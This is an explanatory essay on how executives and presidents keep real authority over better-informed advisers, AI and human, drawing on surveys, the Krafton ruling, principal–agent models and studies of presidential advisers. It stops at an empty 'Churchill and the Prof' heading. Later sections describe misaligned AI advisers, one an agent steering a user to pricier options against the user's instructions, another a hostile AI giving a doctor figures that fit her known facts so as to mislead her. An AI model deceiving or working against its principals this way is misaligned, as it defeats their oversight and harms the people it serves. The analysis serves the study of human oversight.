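# How human decision-makers keep their own judgment when advised by capable AI

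## Leaders who take advice from AI, and what a veto is for

Companies and governments increasingly let AI systems recommend decisions while a chief executive, minister, official or board makes the final choice. This arrangement relies on the decision-maker's power to veto bad recommendations. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have long studied how well that power works when the adviser knows more than the decision-maker. Newer experiments use AI systems as the adviser.

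Suppose an AI system advises the chief executive of an industrial pump maker to buy a smaller rival for $400 million, after reviewing the rival's accounts, contracts and customer records. The chief executive is the *principal*, the person or body that makes the final decision and answers for it. (If the deal needs a board vote, the board is the principal.) The AI system is an *adviser*, which recommends but does not decide. A banker or finance director could fill the same role. If the chief executive rejects the recommendation, she has used her *veto*, or overridden the adviser, whether she then drops the deal, bids $300 million or buys another company. Her *override rate* is the share of recommendations she rejects.

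A principal shows *overreliance* when she approves a deal that was bad, judged on what anyone could have known at the time, and *underreliance* when she rejects a good one. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so it is easier to see over many decisions than in a single one. A principal who approves everything never underrelies, but that doesn't show good judgment.

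*Rubber-stamping* is a different sort of failing because it concerns how she decided, not whether the deal was good. She rubber-stamps when she approves a deal without a check that could have led her to reject it. Reading the whole memo doesn't count as a check if nothing in it could have changed her mind. She can therefore rubber-stamp an excellent acquisition or approve a terrible one after a thorough check. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching and judging for oneself, can lead to rubber-stamping. A crowded board agenda can too, even without any psychological bias.

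This is why a low override rate is hard to interpret. The growth investor General Atlantic has added a non-voting AI called Ada to its five-person investment committee, and according to Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026), Ada agrees with the team 80–90% of the time. We would expect that much agreement if Ada and the humans were both good judges of deals, but also if the humans had started to rely on Ada, or if Ada, which analyses 45 years of deal data, had picked up the committee's old habits.

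### Why the advice is hard to check

By late 2026 an AI adviser can read every contract in a seller's files, build the valuation, rerun it under hundreds of assumptions and draft the board paper much faster than a deal team could. Capgemini Research Institute describes two investment companies, IHC and MGX, that have given AI systems observer seats on their boards.

A full check of that work would mean doing it again, and the principal has neither the time nor, usually, the expertise. A partial check catches only the mistakes in the parts she checks. The obvious signs of a careless adviser, such as sums that don't add up or a missing section, have mostly gone. The remaining errors tend to be in the assumptions. The analysis might use the wrong growth rate, or assume that a customer will stay after the takeover when that customer will leave for reasons no document records. Because the system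 is usually right, most checks find nothing, which makes the next one feel like a waste of time. Yves Caseau, Michelin's chief data and information officer, told Capgemini that someone who blindly trusts an AI that is usually right may miss the occasion when it is wrong.

The chief executive could ask the system to defend its recommendation, but it can easily produce a fluent defence of a bad recommendation as well as a good one. Capgemini cites a Harvard study of how an attempt at validation can turn into persuasion. In Capgemini's survey, 52% of executives worried that they could not verify the quality or relevance of AI output, and only a quarter of organisations had systems for validating and reviewing it. She keeps her formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but real authority, the effective control over what she decides, can move towards whoever has the information.

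### What leaders report

Executives already commonly use AI to support their decisions. Deloitte surveyed more than 9,000 business and human-resources leaders in 89 countries for its 2026 report on workplace trends and found that 60% of executives do so regularly. How much weight they give the AI's advice is harder to establish, and surveys on this have produced conflicting results.

The largest recent survey to ask about trust comes from Charter, a workplace research and media company, which polled 5,002 US office workers in August 2026. All of them worked at companies with at least 100 employees and already used AI at work. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of the 503 executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, as did 34.8% of the 1,547 managers and 16.3% of the 2,952 employees who managed nobody. With groups of that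 size, the two-point difference between managers and executives could easily be chance, but the gap between either group and the other employees is too large for that. *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (International Business Times, 2026) notes that executives were also more than twice as likely as workers to favour AI over a knowledgeable colleague.

Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, told Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, that AI is good at summaries and high-level answers, which are mostly what leaders need, whereas workers deal in specifics, where AI's gaps are easier to see. If his explanation is right, the people with the power to veto AI's advice least often see it fail, but this is a conjecture that Charter did not test.

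A less quoted but more troubling result from the same survey is that executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use AI output they doubted. Yet 81% of executives said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. Automation bias does not describe this well, because a person who doubts the output has already exercised some judgment and then uses it anyway. Elliott suspects that executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake.

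In the second half of 2025, the market-research agency 3Gem surveyed 200 owners, founders, chief executives and other top managers of private companies in the UK. Confluent, which sells data-streaming software, paid for the survey. Its press release, *UK bosses can't make decisions without AI*, reports that 70% of these leaders second-guess their own judgment when it conflicts with AI recommendations, and 46% rely more on AI than on their colleagues' advice. It also reports that 91% would feel more confident using AI if it ran on real-time data, which is Confluent's business.

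These figures call for caution because of the sponsor's interest and because the wording varies. According to the press release, 62% of leaders use AI to make "the majority of their decisions". Confluent's *Quick Thinking 2.0*, the page that advertises the full report, has the same 62% using AI "to make their decisions", which might mean all of them or a few. Second-guessing is also what a sensible principal should do when a competent adviser disagrees with her. The 70% could include people who reconsidered, found the flaw in the AI's case and vetoed it, as well as people who gave in every time.

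Capgemini Research Institute, part of a consultancy that sells AI services, asked more directly how executives tend to respond when AI contradicts their judgment. It surveyed 500 top executives, including 100 chief executives, in August and September 2025. Only 1% said they follow the AI's recommendation, and 16% said they override it. The rest put off the choice: 39% share their reasoning with the AI and work towards a better decision, 27% take the matter to their team, and 17% have the AI rerun the analysis or produce a new recommendation. Almost nobody reported deferring to the AI, yet in the other survey, conducted within a few months of this one, 70% of leaders doubted themselves when the AI disagreed. Both results could be true if executives who talk a decision over with the AI until they agree don't think they "followed" it, even when only they changed their position.

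The results change again when people are asked about principles. O'Bannon (2026), in *Workplace Trust in AI*, reports a Resume Now survey in which 97% of more than 1,000 US workers put human judgment first.

None of these surveys can separate good reliance from bad, because that requires knowing what the person would have decided alone, what the AI recommended, what she then did, and whether her own judgment or the AI's was right. Peck makes part of this point about Charter's survey, which measured stated trust and not whether executives follow AI advice on consequential decisions. An executive who trusts AI over her own judgment may be right to do so. In an experiment, unlike an opinion survey, researchers can fix the right answer in advance and count how often people accept wrong advice.

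### One decision on the record

Lawsuits occasionally reveal how a real decision was made. In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind *Subnautica*, for $500 million, and agreed to pay up to $250 million more if revenue was high enough. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in operational control, and Krafton could dismiss them only for cause. By May 2025 Krafton projected that the sequel would trigger a payment of about $192 million. *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), a ruling of Delaware's Court of Chancery, describes what happened next.

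Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover". His head of corporate development, Maria Park, warned him that dismissing the three for cause would probably not cancel the payment and would expose Krafton to a lawsuit. Kim turned to ChatGPT, which at first also said the payment would be difficult to cancel. He kept consulting it and set up a task force at its suggestion. Within days, ChatGPT had produced a strategy to present the dispute as one about quality and the fans' trust, lock down the publishing rights, and prepare materials for a legal defence. The court found that Krafton carried out most of these recommendations over the following month. Krafton then dismissed all three men. In March 2026 Will held that Krafton had breached the contract, ordered Gill's reinstatement and extended the period for earning the payment.

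Kim deferred to the chatbot only selectively, so automation bias does not fully describe his behavior. He set aside its first answer, which agreed with Park's, and followed its later plan, which served what he already wanted. In the terms above, that looks like underreliance followed by overreliance on the same adviser within a week. The ruling was based on the contract, not on the use of a chatbot, but *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Will also expected executives to exercise independent human judgment.

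### What a veto protects

Krafton's plan was poor legal advice. It also served an aim that the company had agreed in 2021 not to pursue. When the plan failed, Krafton had to answer for it in court, while the chatbot's maker was not a party to the case. A veto might have helped with any of these three problems, but an argument for it based on one may not apply to the others.

The most familiar purpose of a veto is *accuracy*. Suppose the AI's valuation of the rival pump-maker assumes that the rival's largest customer will stay, but that customer has told the chief executive it is leaving. Her veto prevents a mistake. The veto serves this purpose if decisions turn out better, by her own aims, than they would have if she had followed the advice, and with enough decisions one can count how often they do. This case for the veto weakens as advisers improve, because there are fewer mistakes to catch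 and more of the recommendations she wants to reject are right. At some point her vetoes may do more harm than good.

A veto can also protect the principal's *values and aims*. Suppose the AI correctly forecasts that the purchase will return 14% a year if the company closes a plant its founder promised to keep open. The AI pursued returns because someone asked it to or because it could measure them. A more accurate model would recommend the same closure with more confidence. The principal could have written the promise into the instructions, but people often discover what they care about only when a proposal conflicts with it.

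A chief executive acts for a company and a minister for the public, but a veto protects whatever that leader wants, including Kim's wish not to look weak. Giving a human the final decision secures that person's values, which is worth something, but it does not secure the values of the people they are supposed to serve.

The veto's remaining purpose is *accountability*, which requires someone who can explain the decision and bear the consequences. Capgemini treats human leaders as fully accountable when AI influences or enables a decision, though 69% of the executives it surveyed worried about explaining such decisions. Deloitte argues that people accept responsibility more readily when they feel they have real influence over the result, and gives the example of Liberty Mutual, an insurer that lets its claims adjusters explore scenarios with AI and override its suggestions. A veto can serve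 this purpose without being used. A chief executive who approves forty recommendations in a row can answer for them, but only if she understood them and could have stopped any one.

Accountability also depends on other people knowing that a leader consulted an AI, because a board cannot ask why its chief executive followed the AI's advice if it doesn't know there was any. In Charter's survey, 36% of AI users had hidden their use from a manager, colleague or client, and Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs.

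These purposes can conflict. If the chief executive refuses to close the plant, returns will fall, and anyone who scores her vetoes on returns alone will wrongly count that one as an error. She can also make the opposite mistake, which is more convenient for her, by rejecting a forecast she merely dislikes and calling it a matter of values. A fair test is to ask what evidence would change her mind. If better figures on the rival's customers would, she is disputing the forecast's accuracy, and her past record against the adviser's should count. If no figures would, she is defending an aim, and the board should ask whether she has the right to impose it.

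## How control passes to the better-informed adviser

A veto is of little use to a principal who cannot tell which recommendations to reject. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this problem in a setting where nobody is biased or careless. The principal can still end up approving almost everything, because that is her best choice.

### Why an uninformed principal says yes

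Suppose the pump maker's chief executive could buy any of several rivals that look alike from the outside. One purchase would be best for the company and earn it a profit of B. Another would be best for her adviser. In the original model the adviser is a human subordinate, such as a finance director who would like to run the new division. At least one purchase would be a disaster for both of them. Buying nothing earns zero. If the company makes the finance director's favourite purchase, it earns αB on average, where α (alpha), between 0 and 1, measures how well his choice serves her aims.

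Both spend time and effort investigating. The chief executive has probability p of learning what every purchase would pay, and otherwise learns nothing. The finance director has probability q of learning the same. He then makes a proposal and she decides.

If she has learned the payoffs, she picks her own favourite, whatever he proposed. If neither of them has, he admits it, because a blind guess might land him with the disaster too, and the company buys nothing. The trouble starts when he knows and she doesn't. She may well suspect that he is proposing the deal that suits him. But picking another company at random would probably lose money and buying nothing earns zero, while his proposal earns αB on average. So she approves it. Her expected profit, before the cost of investigating, is

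pB + (1 − p)qαB.

If she learns the payoffs 10% of the time and he does 90% of the time, she makes her own choice in 10% of cases, approves his proposal in 81% and buys nothing in 9%. She has formal authority in every case, but real authority only in the first 10%. Her override rate cannot exceed 10%, however self-serving his proposals are. She is still right to rely on him, because if α is 0.7, she earns about 0.67B on average, against 0.1B without him.

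Aghion and Tirole call the principal's approvals rubber-stamping. The term fits a principal who never investigated, but it is a little harsh on one who investigated and found nothing, since her check could have led to a rejection. In the model, how hard she investigates depends on the adviser. Her benefit from investigating is proportional to (1 − αq)B, so it shrinks as he becomes better informed or his aims move closer to hers. When αq rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that benefit falls by four-fifths.

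An uninformed principal has one way to get some use out of her veto, which is to demand proof. If some purchases would suit the finance director but lose the company money, she can refuse to approve anything until he proves that his proposal isn't one of them. She doesn't need to know which purchase is best, but she must be able to verify the proof.

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested the model on 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. Each pair of players was shown 36 cards on a screen. One card was face up and paid both players a small, safe amount. Among the hidden cards, one was best for the principal, another was best for the subordinate and the other 33 paid nothing. Players could buy a chance of seeing all the hidden cards. Principals who saw them always chose the card that was best for themselves. When principals did not see them, they followed the subordinate's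 recommendation in 94.1% of cases.

Players who held the decision bought more information than predicted, and many subordinates bought less. In versions of the game where principals would have earned more by handing over the decision, they did so only about 40% of the time, apparently because they disliked being overruled. People who hold a final decision may therefore check somewhat more than pure self-interest would suggest, but they may also insist on keeping a veto that earns them nothing.

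### What gives a subordinate more control

The paper names six conditions that move real authority towards a subordinate. An AI adviser strengthens some of them much more than others.

Overload is probably the most important way control passes to the adviser. A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each, so she learns less about each proposal and approves more of them uninformed. A single AI adviser that can draft an acquisition paper in an afternoon could overload a chief executive. Greater accuracy may not make up for the volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency where AI-assisted development triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

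*Urgency* has a similar effect. The principal stops investigating when she would lose more from further delay than she expects to gain by overruling the proposal. If the opportunity is short-lived or she trusts the subordinate enough, she doesn't investigate at all. AI could reduce this urgency or add to it. If it prepares a proposal in a day instead of six weeks, the chief executive has almost six more weeks to check it. But if competitors are just as quick, she has no more time than before, and her reading becomes the slowest part of the process.

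When a company can measure performance better, it can pay a subordinate for results. The subordinate then works harder and more often proposes what the principal wants, so the principal has less reason to check the proposals. An AI adviser doesn't need a bonus, but a good measured record gives the principal the same reason to stop checking. That is reasonable for the aims the company measures, but an excellent record on returns doesn't show that an adviser can be trusted to respect a promise to keep a plant open.

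*Several superiors* can supervise worse than one. If the profits are split among many owners, each gets only part of the benefit of investigating and is tempted to leave it to the others. A board whose twelve directors all receive the same AI-written paper has this problem badly, because each can assume that another has checked the figures. Supervision can also improve, however, if there are enough owners and each does a little. Superiors with conflicting aims have more reason to inform themselves, although a clever subordinate can also play them off against each other.

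Aghion and Tirole mention *lenient rules* in their abstract but do not model them separately. The organisation determines how far AI strengthens this condition. A company that lets an AI's proposals take effect unless somebody objects within a day has given away much more control than one that requires somebody to sign off on them and give reasons.

The remaining condition, *reputation*, matters least for AI. A boss may want to be known for overruling people only on important matters, because subordinates who expect her to overrule them don't bother to find good projects. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this deliberate restraint from rubber-stamping. In their theory, a principal who loses control gets more initiative in return, and the best-run firm even gives a boss more subordinates than she can properly supervise. But an AI adviser will search just as thoroughly whether or not the principal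 often overrules it, so she gets no extra effort in return for losing control.

A principal can judge a proposal in her own line of business without much investigation because she already knows the subject. For the same reason, one would expect inexperienced presidents to depend more on their advisers.

An adviser can also gain control by choosing what to present. An AI that examines 200 possible acquisitions and shows the chief executive three has made most of the decision before she sees the options. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes this point about research, and argues that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice.

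### When a human and an AI share the decision

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to a human and an AI who both look for a good project. The human who makes the final decision is here an agent of the organisation, with interests of her own. A hiring manager is one example. So is a chief executive, who decides on behalf of shareholders. She bears the cost of her own effort, while the organisation cares only about the project she picks. Four quantities matter:

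- E is the probability that the AI finds the project that is best for the organisation.
- e is the probability that the human learns what the projects pay. She chooses it by putting in effort, at a cost g(e) to herself.
- α is the fraction of its best possible payoff, B, that the organisation gets from the human's favourite project.
- β (beta) is the fraction of her best possible payoff, b, that the human gets from the organisation's favourite project.

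If the human learns the payoffs, she picks her favourite. If she doesn't but the AI has found the organisation's best project, she accepts its recommendation. If both fail, nothing happens. Her payoff is

eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e).

Finding out for herself is worth b to her. If she fails, the AI still supplies a project worth βb to her with probability E. She therefore gains b − Eβb, or (1 − βE)b, by succeeding, and she increases her effort until the burden of a little more would equal the expected benefit. As E rises, the gain from succeeding falls and so does her effort, even though she keeps the final decision.

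Take α = β = 0.9, so that the human and the organisation want nearly the same thing. Let B = b = 1, and let effort cost her e²/2. The cost of a little more effort is then e, which gives e = 1 − 0.9E. The organisation receives 0.9e + (1 − e)E, with these results:

| AI's chance of success (E) | Human effort (e) | Chance that both fail | Payoff to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0% | 0.90 |
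| 0.45 | 0.60 | 22% | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 8% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0% | 0.99 |

A mediocre AI makes the organisation worse off than no AI. At E = 0.45, the human has cut her effort by about 40%, and the AI makes up for less than half of what she would have found with that effort. The AI must succeed 90% of the time to bring the organisation's payoff back to its level without AI. The human's own payoff, net of effort, still rises from 0.50 without AI to 0.58 at E = 0.45, because she works less.

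Taking the final decision away from her would hardly matter, because with interests this close, formal authority gives her almost no extra reason to look for an answer herself. If the AI decided whenever it had an answer, her effort would be 1 − E and the organisation's payoff would be higher by 0.01E, at most 0.01.

The size of the dip depends heavily on the numbers chosen. In this example, a human without AI finds a project every time, which makes her effort very valuable. If effort cost twice as much, she would succeed only half the time on her own, and the organisation's payoff would rise steadily with E, from 0.45 to nearly 1. With these values of α and β, the dip disappears once her unaided success rate falls below about 55%. So a better AI can be worth having for tasks that people do badly alone, even if it leads them to put in less effort.

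The dip also depends on timing, because the human in the model chooses her effort before she knows whether the AI has found anything. If she could wait, she would work at full effort whenever the AI found nothing, and the payoff at E = 0.45 would be 0.94 instead of 0.72. An AI that reliably reported when it had found nothing would remove the dip altogether.

Advice that arrives first can still do harm. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, studied a decision-maker who sees the advice, understands exactly how reliable it is, and then decides how much more to investigate. They proved that if the truth has only two possible states, such as a customer staying or leaving, AI advice never lowers the average quality of the decision, however much investigation it replaces. The proof covers a broad class of investigation costs. With three states, advice can lower the average quality.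 In their example, a treatment helps low-risk patients a little and severe cases a lot, but harms a third group, and advice can make a doctor confident enough to skip a test that would have prevented mistakes. An acquisition can go wrong in many ways, so it looks more like the three-state problem.

### Paying people to keep checking

An organisation could try to restore the lost effort with bonuses. Suppose it pays one whenever the final answer is right, and a careful check catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a bonus by five percentage points. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, checking raises it by only half a point, so the bonus must be ten times as large to make the same work worthwhile. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that, in general, if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining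 any human effort grows without limit as the AI's errors disappear.

Rarer errors are also a reason to check less, so this matters mainly where a single error does great harm. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, a rational leader might delay the better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. It also suggests a more attractive option, an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which tasks to check.

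Control may pass to the AI suddenly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. She weighs the benefits and drawbacks to herself, but a mistake may harm her institution much more than it harms her. A small difference in her ability to spot errors, or in the AI's quality, can change which option she chooses. A manager who expects checking to decline gradually could therefore miss when it stops. Nobody in this model misjudges the AI, so training people out of automation bias would not prevent the loss of checking.

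These are results about idealised people, but Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found the predicted fall in effort among professional recruiters.

### If the assumptions fail

Athey and colleagues assume that whoever does not make the final decision can report only what the other side can verify. A chief executive can verify that a contract contains a certain clause, but not a forecast of what a rival will earn in five years. When she can't verify a claim, she has to infer from the proposal itself that somebody has found a good project. In the earlier model this inference is sound, because a subordinate who knows nothing would rather say so than risk a disaster. The players in Zurich behaved this way, recommending the safe card at least 95% of the time when they had seen nothing. But an AI bears no loss from a bad acquisition, and it may produce a confident proposal when it has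 found nothing. If a wrong guess loses three times what a right choice earns, an unverified proposal is worth approving only when the AI is right more than 75% of the time.

That calculation assumes the principal knows how good the AI is, and mistakes about E can do damage. If the AI in the worked example succeeds 45% of the time but she believes it succeeds 90% of the time, she cuts her effort to 0.19 and the organisation's payoff drops from 0.72 to 0.54. The opposite mistake does less damage. If she believes that a 90% AI succeeds only 45% of the time, she works harder than she needs to, but the organisation still gets 0.90. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. An improvement in an AI can lead to a loss if people overestimate it, but people who underestimate it still benefit, only more slowly.

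The assumption that matters most is that the AI shares the organisation's aims. In the worked example, whatever the AI finds is worth the full 1 to the organisation, and only the human's interests differ from the organisation's. Suppose instead that the AI looks for the highest measured return and ignores the promise about the plant, so that its choice is worth only 0.5 to the organisation. Suppose also that the chief executive's bonus depends on returns, so that she still gets 0.9 from that choice. She relaxes exactly as before. Greater capability no longer makes up for this, because even an AI that always finds what it is looking for leaves the organisation with 0.54, far below the 0.90 it had without AI.

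The outcome is better if the chief executive cares about the promise too. If the AI's choice is worth only 0.5 to her as well, she has a reason to look for something else. Her effort at E = 1 is 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the organisation gets 0.70. It would have got 0.50 if the AI had made the final decision. Her final say therefore raises the organisation's payoff by 0.20, whereas with a perfectly aligned AI it reduced the payoff by 0.01. In this model, a veto over a highly capable AI is useful mostly as protection against wrong aims, and it works only if the person who holds it dislikes what the AI would choose. According to Athey and colleagues, a company can therefore sometimes gain by deliberately using an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices are bad for the human, to keep her searching.

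An AI adviser's aims can diverge from its user's without the AI intending it. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) calls it "adversarial delegation" when a personal AI agent recommends more expensive options to a user it infers is wealthy, even when the user has asked it not to. The user supplied the private information that makes this possible. A chief executive who gives an AI adviser her company's files and tells it her goals is in a similar position.

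*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows that a decision-maker can fail to catch a misaligned adviser by checking its claims against facts she already knows. Suppose a doctor knows that 40% of patients need a risky treatment. A new attribute splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and everyone in the smaller group needs the treatment while nobody in the larger one does. A misaligned AI could report that two-thirds of the larger group need it and none of the smaller group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with what the doctor knows. She then treats patients in the larger group, who don't need it, and leaves the smaller group untreated.

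Fudenberg and Liang consider the worst case, an AI that knows everything and wants to do harm. Most misaligned advisers would presumably do less damage. Their remedy is to limit how many decisions the AI can influence, which the doctor can do without knowing whether her AI is good or harmful. If only a quarter of patients need the treatment, and the AI receives only an attribute that singles out 1% of patients, it can cause the mistreatment of at most 1%. However, a good AI can also help only that 1%. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a compatible result about handing over decisions altogether. Letting an imperfectly aligned AI decide in a particular context can be rational if it is accurate enough or opens up better options, but letting it decide everything requires nearly perfect alignment.

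## Leaders and dominant human advisers

We can study presidents and prime ministers to see whether control passes to better-informed advisers in practice, as the economic models predict, because historians can often find out later who said what before a decision.

### Two presidents with many of the same advisers

*No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders 2017) compares how two American presidents went to war with Iraq. Before the 1991 war, George H. W. Bush had been envoy to China, ambassador to the United Nations, director of the CIA and vice president. His son George W. Bush, who invaded Iraq in 2003, had almost no foreign policy experience. Both were Republicans, and they shared many advisers. Dick Cheney was defense secretary in the first war and vice president in the second. Colin Powell was the country's top military officer in 1991 and secretary of state in 2003. If good advisers were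 enough, the two governments should have judged the risks about equally well.

Saunders looks at the gap between how risky each plan was and how well the leader estimated and guarded against that risk, not at whether either war was right. In 1991 the gap was fairly small. The elder Bush worried before the fighting began about how it would end, drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and stopped. In 2003 his son chose to invade with a small force. His advisers didn't impose this plan on him, since he had opposed nation-building before he took office. But his administration made only a cursory estimate of what would happen after Saddam Hussein fell, and Saunders thinks a thorough one might have prevented the war.

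Her explanation has three parts, and the first is *monitoring*. An experienced leader knows what to ask and notices gaps in the answers. His advisers know this, so they criticise their own work before he sees it. In October 1990 the elder Bush asked for a briefing on a possible attack. Cheney and Powell first questioned the plan at length at the Pentagon and called parts of it unwise. Cheney concluded that an attack with the forces then in place would be very risky. When Bush heard the briefing the next day, he asked many questions and came to a similar conclusion.

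In March 2003 General Tommy Franks gave George W. Bush his last presentation before the invasion of Iraq. When Bush asked about plans for after the war, Franks replied that there would be "lord mayors" in the major cities and towns. This seemed to satisfy Bush, and there was little follow-up. Bush had asked the right question, but apparently he didn't know enough to see how thin the answer was.

The second part is *delegation*. It can make advisers work harder, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, but Saunders argues that an inexperienced leader may give away more authority than he intends. She draws on the political scientist Steven Callander's point that some expertise cannot be "inverted". A briefing gives the listener facts, but not the expertise to draw his own conclusion from them. Advisers to an inexperienced leader can therefore act as if nobody will check their work.

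In 2003 the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, won control of postwar planning in Iraq. He wanted to show that a small force could topple Saddam, so the Pentagon gathered information mainly about that, and nobody tested the optimistic assumptions about what would happen after Saddam fell. George H. W. Bush delegated too, especially to the military, but he kept the decisions. Powell and Cheney often left his meetings unsure what he wanted and had to learn it later from the national security adviser or from television.

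The third part is *diversity of advice*. An experienced president can tolerate a strong dissenter, but an inexperienced one looks weak if a famous adviser disagrees with him. Powell was the obvious sceptic in 2003. He had dominated the press conference announcing his appointment, and George W. Bush chose Rumsfeld partly as a counterweight. Powell persuaded Bush to involve the United Nations, but Bush then sent him there to argue for the war. Powell had also been sceptical in 1991, when he complained that George H. W. Bush's inner circle was too cosy. But Cheney suggested that he take his alternative, containing Saddam without a war, to the president in a private meeting. The military's concerns later influenced when the elder Bush stopped the fighting.

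Saunders also suspects that advisers give inexperienced leaders proposals that look more certain than they are, because such leaders dislike ambiguity. She admits there is little evidence on whether experience reduces this dislike.

Saunders concludes that an experienced team cannot replace an experienced leader. Powell similarly thought that Cheney had held much the same views in 1991 but was serving a president who was sure of himself at the time. Saunders calls the combination of an inexperienced leader and experienced advisers "excess risk", and includes Harry Truman's first months in office as an example. When the leader and advisers are both experienced, she calls it "controlled risk". An experienced leader with weaker advisers runs a "centralized risk", because too much depends on him.

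Two wars can't establish a general rule, and these two differed in other ways. The attacks of September 11, 2001 came between them, and the 1991 war had a more limited aim. Officials in 2003 may also have avoided studying the war's likely aftermath because bad news would have weakened the case for war. Saunders accepts that this played a part, but finds it puzzling that a president who faced re-election would not want to know what the aftermath might be.

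Inexperience is harder to separate from temperament. Her sources describe the younger Bush as incurious about details, and an incurious leader with decades of experience might not have asked many more questions. The best evidence that experience mattered is Bush's later behavior. By 2007, when he decided to send more troops to Iraq, he was questioning his advisers, listening to outside experts and overruling powerful opponents of the plan. His temperament had presumably not changed much in four years. But by then the war was going visibly badly and Rumsfeld had left, so experience was not the only thing that had changed.

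Experience has a cost too. One scholar whom Saunders cites thought that the elder Bush's knowledge may have intimidated people who disagreed with him.

### What advisers changed in 2,685 meetings

Famous wars are an unusual sample of decisions. For *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) collected records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They examined whether presidents made more aggressive decisions when their advisers were more *hawkish*, meaning readier to threaten or use force.

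They first had to measure the hawkishness of 1,134 people, many of whom had died. They estimated it from each person's background, because inferring it from what the person recommended in the meetings would have been circular. Using Cold War surveys of the American foreign-policy elite, which included fifteen questions about matters such as using force to contain communism, they trained a statistical model to predict the answers from background details including decade of birth, education, party, and military, combat and diplomatic experience. They then applied the model to the biographies of everyone who spoke, adjusting for the two parties' changing positions early in the Cold War.

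Each score therefore estimates what someone with that career would typically have believed. It will be wrong about many individuals, but people at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely than people at the 20th to recommend force or conflict.

The presidents were really consulting their advisers. In a sample of meetings, about a third of the presidents' statements asked for information or advice, and 64% of the meetings included some disagreement. The researchers then identified 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force, and 248 were cooperative. For each meeting, they averaged the advisers' hawkishness, giving more weight to those who spoke more.

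The predicted number of conflictual decisions per formal meeting more than tripled, from 0.125 to 0.406, between the most dovish advice and the most hawkish, holding the president's own hawkishness constant. These are the extremes of a forty-year record, so replacing one adviser would usually matter much less. The president's own hawkishness had no consistent effect, but the record covers only eight presidents, and one unusual president could distort that result.

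The main difficulty is that advisers were not randomly assigned to meetings. A president who already wants to use force might invite hawks, or let them do most of the talking. To address this, Jost and colleagues compared meetings under the same president and controlled for the topics discussed. In a separate test that did not use the meetings, they found that the United States entered more military disputes in months when its most senior officials were more hawkish. Hawkishness also varied at least 5.6 times as much within administrations as between them, so presidents were not simply hiring people who thought as they did.

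These checks make it less likely that presidents had simply arranged to hear what they already believed. But a threat that the researchers' measures missed could still have both brought hawks into meetings and made force more attractive. The records also don't show whether an adviser changed a president's mind or advised a president who had no firm view, and they don't cover lobbying before a meeting.

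Jost and colleagues also tested Saunders's idea by asking whether hawkish advisers had less influence over presidents who were more experienced relative to their advisers. They found no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against a simple version of her argument, because the estimate is imprecise. By a rough calculation from one of their main models, widening the experience gap by one standard deviation could make the advisers' effect anywhere from almost two-thirds smaller to four-fifths larger.

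Jost and colleagues measured whether decisions became more aggressive, while Saunders studied how carefully anyone had examined the plan. An experienced president might be as easy to push towards force as an inexperienced one, but insist on a better plan for using it. The evidence that advisers influence decisions is stronger than the evidence that experience protects a leader from that influence.

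What a leader hears also depends on which departments are represented. *Informing the Leader* (Schub 2022) analysed 5,400 texts from American crises during the Cold War. State Department officials talked more than others about an adversary's politics and expressed more uncertainty, but they were just as likely as Defense Department officials to recommend force. Schub attributes the greater uncertainty to the subject matter, because one can often count an enemy's tanks, but it is much harder to know how united its people are or how long they will fight. If a president stops listening to his diplomats, he loses their information about the adversary's politics and hears less about how uncertain such judgments are.

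This suggests another explanation for 2003. The administration's worst misjudgments concerned Iraqi politics, and the departments best equipped to assess Iraqi politics had little say. A better-informed president might have noticed that their views were missing, but a rule requiring the president to hear from those departments might have helped even an inexperienced one. Such a rule would resemble what the political scientist Alexander George called "multiple advocacy", a balanced debate between advisers.

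### Churchill and the Prof

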